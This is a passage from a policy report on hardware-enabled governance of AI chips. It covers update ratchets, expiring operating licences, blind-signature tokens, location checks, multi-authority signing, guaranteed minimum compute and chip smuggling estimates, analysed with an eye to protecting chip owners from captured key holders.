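Many security fixes restrict what a chip allows. Suppose the counter in version 7 misses operations on 4-bit numbers, so a developer who uses only such numbers can train a model of any size. A fix would block runs that the chip now allows, which a ratchet forbids. With voluntary updates, the key holders could publish the fix, but the developers exploiting the flaw would be the least likely to install it. Aarne and Petrie call this a potentially significant drawback.

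It would not affect every repair, because if a flaw lets thieves steal a model, its owner has good reason to want it fixed. Attestations would also show which owners were still running a faulty version, and governments could fine those owners or cut off their supply of new chips.

The chip could also check a repair against the text of the published rule instead of the behavior of the faulty version. The text of version 7 forbids all training above 10^26 operations, so a repair that blocks only those runs takes away nothing the owner was entitled to. However, the key holders would have to prove that the repaired counter matched a precise definition of "operation", and somebody would have had to write that definition before the chips went on sale. Any gap in the definition would let a captured key holder disguise a new restriction as a repair.

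Finding the flaws before sale would be better, but even very careful developers miss some. Cedar's developers found several bugs while proving important properties of their language. They found nearly two dozen more by testing their program against a formal model of how it should behave, according to Cutler and colleagues.

Rules that restrict a particular kind of work, such as reinforcement learning, would be especially difficult to maintain and would not last as long as a numerical cap. To enforce such a rule, the guarantee processor might use a classifier, a program that guesses from measurements what a job is doing. Petrie and Aarne expect determined developers to keep altering forbidden jobs until the classifier lets them through. Each improvement to the classifier would block something the old version allowed, so the ratchet would reject it, and the chip would keep the first version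 while evasion methods improved.

### New dangers and a general pause

A ratchet also prevents governments from responding to dangers they discover after the chips are sold, so Aarne and Petrie think it is unreasonable in many cases. They note that it would also rule out new kinds of control, such as discretionary enforcement mechanisms, and that this restriction is useful against abuse but could turn out to be a serious limitation.

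The most drastic response to a new danger would be a general pause in AI development. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) examine what governments would need for one. They distinguish between restricting the initial training of models, further training, and inference, which means running finished models. If someone has already trained a dangerous model, a cap on training is no longer enough and governments have to restrict inference. A chip with a ratchet could never accept that restriction if its first ruleset allowed unlimited inference. Barnett and colleagues also consider that world leaders might not act until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm. The first rulesets would then probably be permissive, and a ratchet would keep them that way.

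Governments could still impose a pause without using the chips' own rules. Barnett and colleagues rate data-centre controls, such as limits on the connections between chips, as technologically ready, but give hardware-enabled mechanisms their lowest rating. Governments could also stop factories making more chips. These measures are harder to abuse than an update because they are slower and more visible. Officials would also usually need legal authority and the cooperation of people on site.

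They would not work well against a data centre whose location is secret or whose government refuses to cooperate. The ability to stop a chip by changing its rules would be most valuable there, and a ratchet gives up that ability. How much this matters depends on how quickly a danger might appear. Governments can probably manage without emergency updates if they are likely to have a year or more of warning, but a pure ratchet looks like a bad choice if they may have only weeks.

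### A fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve

A cap on operations becomes looser over time even if the key holders never sign another update, because researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of roughly two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the annual gain at about sixfold. As a check, it compared individual models with earlier ones of similar ability and found savings in computation of twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but it describes this method as quite unreliable.

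If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of 10^26 operations achieves as much as 10^26 × g^t operations with the original methods. The table gives the results for three values of g.

| Yearly gain | Time until a run of 10^26 is worth 10^27 | Worth of a run of 10^26 after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 3 × 10^27 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 8 × 10^29 |
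| 10 times | 1 year | 10^31 |

Progress is unlikely to be this smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A cap might therefore work for several years and then become much less effective after a single discovery.

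The designer could allow for this by starting with a lower cap. To keep a run in five years from achieving more than 10^26 operations would today, the cap would have to start at 3 × 10^24 if efficiency doubled every year, or at about 10^22 if it improved sixfold every year. The lower cap would rule out much work that is harmless now.

The first ruleset could also include a timetable for tightening the cap. The cap could start at 10^26 and halve every year, and updates could slow the decline but never speed it up. This would still be a ratchet, because owners would know the timetable when they bought the chips and no update could make it worse. But owners would depend on the key holders for regular updates to slow the decline, so a captured key holder could gain power over them just by not issuing any.

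Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms would cause the same problem on older chips that have no guarantee processor, whatever rules the new chips have. That is true at first, but the old chips will gradually become a small share of the total, while the ratchet would apply to nearly all of their replacements.

### Starting strict after a major incident

Aarne and Petrie describe one situation in which a ratchet would work well. After a major incident, governments are convinced that advanced AI is dangerous but very unsure how dangerous. They pause frontier research and begin producing chips that block all jobs above a moderate size. The rules then become a list of allowed jobs, and each update adds a type that researchers have shown to be safe.

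The first restricted chips would go to data centres that run approved models for customers. As the list of exceptions grew, research could move to the new chips too, and eventually those chips would handle almost all AI inference. Later updates could also permit important work unrelated to AI. The key holders would never need to add a restriction, because the first ruleset would already contain all of them.

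Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this may seem extreme, but they point out that almost all the world's computing power would be free of the restrictions at the start. That would be true if the incident happened today, since no AI chip yet enforces rules of this kind, but it would not stay true for long after such chips went on sale. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had a ratchet and all the old ones stayed in use, only 10% of computing power would then be free of the rules. With sixfold growth, it would be 17%.

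Whether the plan could work would then depend on when the incident happened. Suppose chips with a ratchet had been on sale for two years with permissive rules. Most of the world's computing power would be on chips that could never accept the strict ruleset, and governments could put that ruleset only on chips made after the incident.

If the premise holds, the unrestricted chips keep the plan from disrupting ordinary business, but they can also run the research that the governments have paused. Inspectors or other outside controls would have to enforce the pause on those chips, possibly for a long time. Epoch AI estimates that old chips stay useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years, assuming that the supply of new ones keeps growing quickly. Petrie and Aarne, who cite the estimate, note that slower growth would make the period longer, and a pause in frontier research could well slow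 that growth.

Selective loosening would also be a bigger problem here than in a fleet that started with permissive rules. When almost everything is forbidden, each exception is valuable, and the key holders decide whose work to approve first. An exception for a particular model may satisfy every test of uniformity, because any owner who had the model could run it, but if the model is B's trade secret, only B benefits. Exceptions would be fairer if they covered anything that passed a published test, which C could take as easily as B.

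### Restrictions that lapse by themselves

A compromise would allow new restrictions for a limited time. The chip's permanent firmware would store a base ruleset that updates could only loosen, along with a separate temporary restriction that ended on a fixed date. After that date, the chip would return to the base ruleset without anyone's permission. This is the opposite of the flexHEG default, in which a chip that receives nothing from the key holders stops or falls back on its guaranteed minimum.

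Temporary restrictions would let governments stop a dangerous kind of training within days, then pass a law or send inspectors while the restrictions lasted. A short restriction could also close a security loophole while owners and key holders agreed on a lasting repair. But temporary restrictions could not sustain a long pause, such as the one in a plan that Barnett and colleagues examine, which would prevent the development of superintelligent AI for two decades.

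The main danger is that the key holders could sign a new 90-day restriction whenever the last one ends, making the restriction effectively permanent. The firmware therefore has to limit the total restricted time, for instance to 90 days in any 365. A captured key holder could then block work for at most a quarter of the time. That is still a serious loss, but an owner can plan around it, which is impossible if the rules can change permanently at any moment.

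The limit is only as reliable as the chip's clock. Petrie and Aarne suggest either a secure clock or a counter of the chip's working cycles. The counter would be a poor choice here because a chip left idle by the restriction would count more slowly and stay restricted for longer than 90 days.

Temporary restrictions also bring back the problem of updates that single out an owner for stricter rules. A pure ratchet prevents those, although it still allows updates that favour one owner. The chip would have to apply the uniformity checks to each temporary restriction, and even one that passed could hurt one owner most. If C is halfway through a large training run and its rivals have just finished theirs, a 90-day ban on large runs would apply to everyone but mainly delay C. Thirty days' notice would give C some time to prepare, but in an emergency it would also give the people who caused the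 emergency time to finish what they were doing.

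## Stopping key holders from targeting an owner by withholding permission

Uniformity checks and ratchets only examine updates, so neither can stop a key holder from throttling C by letting its operating licences run out. A designer therefore also has to limit the key holder's power to refuse renewals.

### Why silence has to stop the chip

The flexHEG design depends on chips needing permission to run, so it cannot solve the problem by removing that requirement. Without expiry dates, owners could ignore stricter rules. Owners also control the cables to their chips, so they could block any message that ordered a chip to stop. Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely. An owner gains nothing by blocking a new licence, because the chip stops without one.

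Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first rulesets might last only a month, so that everyone would receive repairs quickly, and that later ones could last longer, for example three months. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner can ignore an update only until their current licence expires. Short licences therefore help governments enforce new rules but give an owner little time to respond to a refusal. With one-month licences, C would have at most a month to find help. Six-month licences would cover a wait as long as Anthropic's for a final judgment, but would also let every owner put off a new rule for six months.

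The term "operating licence" comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, which compared these licences to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Operating licences for AI chips are still a proposal, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) writes that hardware off-switches are at the research stage and thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states would not accept giving one authority so much leverage over them. Ansari adds that people have proposed sharing the authority among several countries, but nobody has designed a way to do this in detail.

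### How a chip asks for a licence

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the request step by step. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, sit throughout the chip, and each performs some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. Every block works independently:

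1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a 128-bit random number and sends it out of the chip.
3. The chip's owner normally passes the number on to the authorizer, meaning whoever holds the key that signs licences.
4. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
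6. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops doing its part and the chip's calculations fail.

The random number stops an owner from using a licence twice. It also limits each licence to one block on one chip, so the authorizer has to answer every request separately and can ignore some of them.

The random number doesn't identify C, but its delivery probably does, because the request comes from C's account or network address and the authorizer needs to know where to send the reply. The quantity of random numbers also helps identify the owner. If each chip has 1,000 blocks, C's 150,000 chips send 150 million random numbers whenever they all renew, while B's send 190 million.

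Some of Petrie's alternative blocks would identify the chip directly. One kind sends a permanent identity number and a running count instead of a random number. Another relies on a secret that the block and the authorizer share in advance. If every block has its own secret, the authorizer must know which block sent a request before it can answer. Petrie suggests combining several kinds of block for security, but even one kind that reveals the chip's identity would make the whole chip recognisable. Petrie leaves open who the authorizer should be and how it should decide.

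### One licence for the whole fleet

The simplest remedy is to eliminate individual requests. The key holders could sign and broadcast a single licence, for instance one allowing all chips running version 8 or later to operate until 1 May. The licence doesn't identify any particular chip, so the same copy works for every owner. If somebody cut C's connection, C could get the licence from another owner and carry it into the building on a memory stick. The key holders could withhold permission from C only by withholding it from all ten owners.

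This protection fails if the licence is secret. The key holder could give it privately to the other nine owners, who might welcome a competitor's shutdown. To prevent that, the chips should accept a licence only with proof that its full text is in the transparency log and that enough witnesses have signed the entry. C could then read the licence as soon as anyone else could use it.

A fleet-wide licence can't be tied to a random number generated by each chip, so the chip needs another way to recognise an old licence. A guarantee processor with a secure clock can check the licence's date. Petrie's blocks have no clock, but a modified block could record each licence it used in memory that can be written only once. Petrie calculates that 2,000 bits of such memory would be enough for daily licences over five years. A clock is better, because a chip without one could spend a year in storage and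 then use all the licences saved during that year.

Broadcasting also avoids sending data out of the building. Petrie estimates that the random numbers from one chip would total about 10 kilobytes, and expects that sending them out would worry operators of data centres with no internet connection. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through a data diode.

The drawback is that the key holders can no longer refuse a licence to a single chip, even if it is stolen or missing, or to a single developer who has failed a safety audit.

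### Tokens that hide who is asking

Some permissions are not meant for everyone. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a licence for very large training runs that only audited developers would receive. The authorizer must then handle individual requests, but cryptography can hide who makes them.

The cryptographer David Chaum introduced a method for this, the blind signature, in 1982. It lets an authority sign a number without seeing it. In the version based on RSA, a widely used signature system, the authority publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Its signature on a number m is m^d mod N, where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. An owner who wants a signature on m without revealing it picks a random number r and sends

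m × r^e mod N.

The authority raises this to the power d. Because d reverses the effect of e, the result is m^d × r mod N. The owner divides by r, modulo N, and is left with m^d, a valid signature on m. The authority has seen only a scrambled number, so when m turns up later it can't tell who asked for the signature. (Practical systems also hash and pad m before signing.)

Privacy Pass, an internet standard since 2024, uses tokens of this kind to let people prove to a website that they have passed a check without revealing who they are. For AI chips, a similar scheme might work as follows:

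1. Before a chip leaves the factory, it collects 60 blindly signed tokens, one for each month of a five-year life.
2. Each month the owner sends one token and the chip's new random number through a relay that hides the sender's address.
3. The authority checks the signature on the token, records the token as spent and signs a licence for the random number.

The authority can tell that each request comes from a genuine chip, but not which chip. In the invented fleet, a random request has a 15% chance of being C's.

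The chip has to collect its tokens before anyone has a reason to target its owner. If C had to apply for new tokens every month under its own name, the authority could refuse to sign them, and the blinding wouldn't protect C. Tokens also can't fully protect a developer whose licence depends on an audit, because a hostile auditor can fail the developer before the authority issues any token.

The scheme also needs a single public signing key, because otherwise the authority could sign C's tokens with a special key and recognise them later. C would also have to spread its requests over the month, since 150,000 arriving at once would reveal that they came from C. These requirements make tokens a poor substitute for a broadcast when the permission is meant for the whole fleet.

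### Location checks that do not distinguish between chips

A chip that has to prove its location depends on replies from a landmark, and withholding those replies can stop the chip as effectively as withholding a licence. Many proposals for location checks identify the chip. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could require new chips to attest to their location in order to function. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends combining delay measurements with a central registry of chips. The pending Chip Security Act, in the passage Rehman quotes, would require a way to verify whether "the product" has been illegally diverted, so an inspector would normally need to know which product it is.

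Petrie and colleagues describe an alternative in which the chip sends the landmark an anonymous signal, times the reply and checks for itself whether it is close enough. Aarne and Petrie think a location lock could give whoever runs the landmarks some control over where chips may operate without letting them discriminate between devices.

Petrie and colleagues also note that an authority could defeat the anonymity by refusing to answer any signal whose sender does not identify itself. Owners on good terms with the authority would give their names and keep running. C would get no reply whether it gave its name or not. Removing the chip's identity from the signal would not prevent this, because friendly owners could register their network addresses with the authority instead. The same tactic would work against anonymous tokens.

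Anonymity therefore protects C only if the authority has to answer everyone. Petrie and colleagues mention that a landmark could be a flexHEG device. Its permanent firmware could then answer every signal the same way and attest that it was doing so. The authority might still filter the traffic before it reached the landmark. But if several states ran landmarks nearby, C would need a reply from only one.

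C's location can also identify it. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that must receive a landmark's reply within two milliseconds of sending a request has to be within 200 kilometres of the landmark. If C's data centre is the only one within that range, switching off the landmark stops only C. Allowing 20 milliseconds extends the range to 2,000 kilometres and would probably include other owners, but the check then shows little more than which part of the world the chip is in.

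### Permission from any one of several authorities

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so an owner's chips would stop only if all of them refused. In an earlier design, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie instead suggested requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two thirds of them, in case a chip owner obtained one regulator's key.

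The two suggestions protect against different dangers. If a licence needs signatures from m of n authorities, any n − m + 1 of them can block an owner by refusing to sign. The table shows the results for five authorities.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop C | Stolen keys that unlock any chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The second and third columns add up to six, so a designer can't improve one without making the other worse. Two signatures may be a sensible compromise for five governments, because a thief would need two keys and the three governments that can pass an update in the invented fleet could not stop C by refusing to sign.

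Licences should need fewer signatures than updates. Requiring many signatures makes it harder to impose a new rule, but if licences required as many, a small group of key holders could shut an owner down by refusing to sign.

A low threshold makes updates harder to enforce, though. If three governments approved version 9, the other two could keep issuing licences that accepted version 8. To prevent this, the chip's permanent firmware would have to take the minimum version from the public log. The two governments could then keep C running but not exempt it from the rules. C also needs authorities willing to sign. Unless a foreign government had promised in advance to renew every licence automatically, it might hesitate to help a company whose own government wants to stop it.

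### Extending the current rules

Rulesets expire, as licences do, so key holders can also stop chips by not approving a new ruleset. If approvers who each have a veto can't agree on one before the old one expires, every chip locks down. A single approver could therefore demand concessions in return for its signature. An approver that had secretly found a way to free its own chips from the rules could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

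Aarne and Petrie's solution is to let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of the current ruleset. With three approvers, any two could then keep the chips running. Two could also refuse together and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage as a way to force the others to share the benefits of AI more fairly or accept stricter safety rules.

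To protect owner C, the extension has to apply to a version of the ruleset rather than to a list of chips. A majority of key holders that wanted to stop C would then have to let the ruleset expire for the whole fleet. If the majority could extend it for chosen chips only, leaving C's chips off the list would have the same effect as refusing C a licence.

### Computations that need no permission

If C's permission does run out, the guaranteed minimum limits the damage. This works only if the chip can recognise the permitted computations without help from the key holders.

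The chip could verify that a job is running in a small cluster by using Petrie and Aarne's procedure for forming encrypted clusters, which begins with a list of the chips involved. The permanent firmware could count the chips on the list and refuse to start if there were more than 1,000. The chips would also compare fingerprints of their lists to stop an owner from linking overlapping groups into one large cluster. They would have to identify one another by factory certificates so that nobody could exclude C's chips.

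A cluster's isolation is harder to check than its size. The firmware can count the data leaving the cluster and limit how fast it leaves, but somebody has to choose a limit low enough to make the cluster useless as part of a larger one. Ansari describes a proposal to limit communication outside an authorised group of chips to less than one gigabyte per second, and notes that nobody has published a quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate work.

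Recent training methods need much less communication than older ones. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on distant machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At one gigabyte per second, a cluster could send out 2.3 terabytes in that time, enough for a copy of a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. C might then be able to use its small clusters as a single large one. At one megabyte per second, sending the same copy would take 23 days, although compression would shorten this. A cluster could still exchange text with thousands of customers at once at the lower speed.

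The minimum could also include specific workloads that an authority has permanently approved. The authority would sign a fingerprint of the program, the model and its safeguards. When an owner loads the workload, the guarantee processor recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches the signed one. It must also ensure that the chip runs nothing else. In one of Petrie and Aarne's methods, the developer declares every operation in advance and the guarantee processor compares the actual work with the declaration. This suits models that perform the same steps for every input, but not mixture-of-experts models, which send different inputs through different parts of the network.

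The signature never expires, so an authority that turns against C can't withdraw its approval. But the authority also can't withdraw it if the model proves dangerous, and Petrie and colleagues warn that people may not discover a model's full potential for misuse until long after its release. They also warn that states able to approve their own workloads could undermine international rules.

Petrie and colleagues write that if authorities approved most popular models and common simulations, most chips used for inference could run without a licence, and only developers would need to apply for one. The benefit to C would depend on whether the authorities approved models that C could obtain.

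### How large the minimum should be

Petrie and Aarne say that a minimum set too high would weaken governance, and one set too low would be almost the same as having no minimum. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a cluster could qualify if it is too small to do anything highly dangerous, or if malicious actors could get as much computing power elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie give small clusters of consumer chips as an example of what such actors could obtain. For comparison, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets its threshold for monitoring clusters at the equivalent of 16 H100s.

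The next table shows what C could do with different limits if its chips match the H100 (about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, according to Petrie and Aarne) and training runs at 40% of that speed. The 40% and the resulting times are illustrative and do not come from the flexHEG reports.

| Largest cluster allowed | Number of clusters C could run | Time for one cluster to perform 10^25 operations |
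|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 9,375 | 25 years |
| 100 chips | 1,500 | 4 years |
| 1,000 chips | 150 | 5 months |
| 10,000 chips | 15 | 15 days |
| No limit | 1 | 1 day |

A limit of 1,000 chips is generous, because C could still reach the invented fleet's cap of 10^25 operations in five months without a licence. Above that same level, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A government that wanted to prevent such runs by withholding licences would need a limit closer to 100 chips, or a separate cap on total operations within the minimum. The separate cap would let C keep larger clusters for other work, but the permanent firmware would then have to count both chips and operations reliably.

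### What C would keep

With a limit of 1,000 chips, C's 150 clusters could all keep working at full speed. Each cluster of H100s would have 80 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold any model C is likely to offer customers. C could therefore keep selling access to its models, adapting them and running small experiments.

C would fall behind in training new models. If the fleet's cap rose to 10^26 operations, a licensed competitor with as many chips as C could complete a training run of that size in about ten days, while one of C's small clusters would need four years.

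Slowing every chip would be worse for C's business and less effective against large training runs. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which a chip drops to 1% of normal performance when its licence expires. C would lose 99% of its capacity to serve customers, but it could still put all 150,000 chips on a single job and perform 10^25 operations in about 14 weeks, sooner than a 1,000-chip cluster at full speed. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects to complete shutdowns because many threats don't require one and because a shutdown disrupts other work on the same system. A slowdown to 1% would disrupt that work almost as badly.

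### Why the first chips may not have a minimum

Aarne and Petrie expect the guaranteed minimum to be very difficult to build into early flexHEG chips, though they think engineers might add it later. The permanent firmware would have to verify a cluster's size and isolation correctly from the start, because nobody could force owners to install a fix. An error in this check could let owners run large clusters without a licence for as long as the chips lasted.

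A cruder minimum might be ready sooner. A chip without a licence could disable its fast connection to other servers and work only with the chips in its own server, which often holds eight. The firmware would not need a list of chips or an exchange of keys between servers, but it would still have to limit the speed of the remaining connection. C would be left with 18,750 separate servers, enough to serve many existing models but not to train a large new one.

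Petrie's security blocks would have to change to support any minimum, because they control operations that both large and small jobs use. Petrie suggests that future licences could permit only particular models or workloads. A designer could also put the blocks only in the connections between servers, so that an expired licence would disconnect a cluster's servers without stopping their chips.

### Stopping everyone at once

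Even with a fleet-wide licence and several independent authorities, the key holders can stop all large-scale work by refusing to renew anything. Some people see this power as an advantage. Barnett and colleagues want governments to be able to order a coordinated halt if AI becomes too dangerous. Aarne and Petrie discuss giving each major approver a permanent veto over the whole industry, because AI development could affect everyone's survival. They think this would be more practical if research chips were separate from those that run finished models, which could keep operating under the guaranteed minimum. The draft treaty would go further by letting its executive council disable particular chips whose compliance it can't verify. A fleet-wide licence would remove that selective power.

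A general shutdown is harder to abuse than a refusal aimed at C because it also stops the key holder's own chips and those of its allies. That deterrent is weak if the key holder has enough older chips without guarantee processors. A two-week lapse in the middle of C's largest training run could also hurt C more than the other owners. Threatening a shutdown might be enough. If the key holder threatened to let the licence lapse unless C handed over its best model, the other nine owners would have a reason to press C to agree.

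## Handling cases that call for singling out an owner

An update limit stops a captured key holder from singling out an owner, but it also stops an honest key holder who has a good reason to do so. For example, smugglers may be running some of the chips, an owner may have committed a crime that no chip can detect, or a hospital may need to keep its chips running when a rule makes other owners stop. Before giving key holders a targeted power for such cases, a designer should check whether a rule for everyone, or courts, police and power companies, could handle them.

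### Smuggled and missing chips

The flexHEG reports' main example of useful discretion is refusing licences to chips in the wrong hands. If the authorities learn that a terrorist group has some chips, they stop renewing the licences and the chips stop working. Aarne and Petrie also describe a "missing chips problem" between governments. A state that had agreed to limit its AI work could move chips to a secret site and report them lost, and its rivals could not tell whether the loss was real. They would worry less if they could confirm that nobody was licensing those chips. But Petrie and colleagues note that proving that no licence exists is harder than proving that one does.

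Smuggling is already common. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. One method added up the known allegations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and scaled the total up for unreported cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each might sell, giving a median of about 700,000. The similar results lend the estimate some support, but both methods depend on press reports and on allegations that prosecutors have mostly not yet proved in court.

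Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Refusing licences works only on chips that the authorities know about. Epoch AI's median assumption is that a quarter of diverted computing power is publicly known, though it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If the authorities know no more than the public does, about three quarters of the smuggled chips would keep their licences, which a front company could renew. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting on a Singaporean cloud company that seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported.

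### A location rule for every chip

A location rule can restrict smuggled chips even if nobody has noticed the smuggling. Every chip in the fleet would regularly need a quick reply from a landmark server, and without one it would fall back on its guaranteed minimum. For example, if the rule required a reply within 10 milliseconds and the nearest landmark was in Kuala Lumpur, a chip smuggled to Shenzhen would fail, however good its connection. The cities are about 2,500 kilometres apart, so a signal through optical fibre takes at least 25 milliseconds to get there and back.

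*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this kind of tracking as relatively imprecise, but says engineers could probably add it to a working flexHEG in less than a year. Petrie and colleagues say that it can typically identify only the country a chip is in. That would be enough to detect a chip's journey from Malaysia to China, but not to tell which side of a border a nearby data centre is on.

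Most existing proposals, including the Chip Security Act, provide only for reporting. Under *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), manufacturers would issue a firmware update, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, would periodically ask exporters or users to have their chips signal the nearest landmark. Someone would still have to act on a bad result. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes a separate hardware chip that enforces the location limit itself, after another system has identified the AI chip. A designer who wanted all chips treated the same way would have to leave out that identification step.

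A location rule doesn't stop a thief who keeps the chips in a permitted region, or a customer in Shenzhen who rents chips in Malaysia over the internet. US rules generally allowed such rentals when Epoch AI published its estimate. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The data centres and exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers, which a chip can't do.

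The ordinary ruleset also makes smuggling less worthwhile, because a smuggled chip still enforces the same training cap as every other chip. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that strong flexHEGs would remove the need for location checks. This holds only if the enclosure survives, and in a secret laboratory no inspector would interrupt an attack on it. Aarne and Petrie want inspectors and intelligence agencies to look for secret data centres full of tampered chips, among other threats.

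When a state claims to have lost chips, a count of licence requests could tell its rivals whether anyone is still running them. If every chip renewed its licence with the anonymous monthly tokens described earlier, the authority would know how many requests it received but not who sent them. If a state reports 5,000 chips lost and attestations account for the other 995,000 chips in the invented fleet, the authority should receive 995,000 requests. If it receives a million, somebody is running the missing chips. This count would be impossible if a licence were broadcast to the whole fleet, because chips would not have to send requests.

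### Chips whose keys someone has copied

A thief who extracts a chip's secret key can impersonate that chip, join a cluster and report false totals of operations. The other chips should then refuse to work with that key, but a captured key holder with the power to exclude keys could use it against C.

The firmware can avoid giving anyone that power by rejecting a key when there is proof that it was copied, instead of when someone orders it to. Each chip would number its signed statements and never use a number twice. If a thief and the original chip both use the key, they will probably eventually sign two different statements with the same number. Anyone who finds the pair can publish it in the transparency log. Every other chip then checks the two signatures and rejects the key from then on.

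This check was worked out for this report and does not come from the flexHEG reports. It would miss a thief who destroyed the original chip and used the key in only one place. It would also fail if the manufacturer kept copies of the keys, because the manufacturer could then forge a pair of statements against any chip. To prevent this, the chip would have to generate its key internally and never release it.

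### Offences that a chip cannot see

Suppose C uses its chips to run a model that breaks into other companies' computers. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip can't distinguish searching for security flaws to repair them from searching for flaws to exploit them. They mention that a trusted third party could give the chip information about the circumstances, but that party would then have the power to stop anyone it liked.

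The advantage of refusing C a licence is that officials don't have to enter its data centre or get help from the local police. This matters most if the data centre is in a country whose government protects C. Refusal is not especially fast, though, because with three-month licences C could keep running for about six more weeks on average.

Cutting off the electricity can be much quicker. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, C's 150,000 chips would use about 210 megawatts. That much power must reach the site through a few high-voltage lines, and a power company could disconnect those lines within minutes of an order. Backup generators might keep the site running for a day or more, and if the data centre had its own power station, police would have to go there to shut it down. Cutting the power would also interrupt service for innocent customers who rent C's chips.

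Disconnecting the site from the internet would suit this offence better. It would immediately end the attacks on other companies and leave the chips intact, but C could still train a new model inside the building. If the training were the danger, officials would need to cut the power or seize the equipment.

Sanctions and prosecutions mostly affect what an offender can do later. Under the new export rule, the Commerce Department may respond to evasion with trade blacklists, temporary export bans and import restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). These measures would prevent C from buying more chips but leave it with the ones it had. Prosecutors also act against individuals. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia, over a scheme involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300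 chips (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026, citing the Financial Times). In October American authorities arrested the owner of a Californian company accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

Such cases can come long after the crime. The largest indictment in Epoch AI's list alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone. An official order can come faster than a trial. Epoch AI notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public.

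### Who has to wait for the court

Delay protects an owner only if officials have to wait before they act. If they need a court order to cut C's power, C keeps running while the judge considers the evidence. If they can act first and C has to sue, the delay harms C instead. Anthropic had to sue after officials acted against it, although all of those measures were outside the chip.

Outside measures at least need several people to cooperate, and any of them could object, ask for the legal basis or tell a journalist.

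Waiting is sometimes dangerous. C could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about a day and copy the model out of the building soon after, before most courts could hear both sides. Judges can issue urgent orders in hours, but usually after hearing only the government. The most sensible arrangement is probably an urgent order that lasts a few days, followed by a hearing at which the government must justify extending it.

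None of this works against an offender whose own government refuses to act. The fleet's ordinary rules would still keep such an owner from exceeding the training cap, but not from doing harm that the rules permit. Being unable to stop that harm is the largest loss from giving up targeted licences. Targeted licences would stop it only if the key holders agreed to use them, and the offender's government might be one of the key holders.

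### Exemptions for hospitals, researchers and armed forces

Some owners have good reason to want more freedom than others. A key holder can exempt them by name or by workload, meaning the kind of computation they run. If there are ten owners, exempting nine by name has the same effect as targeting the tenth.

The export rule of November 2026 contains an exemption based on who owns the chips and another based on what the chips do. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter meets reporting requirements. It also restricts data centres that serve Chinese companies, but exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people, because the Bureau of Industry and Security sees less danger in them.

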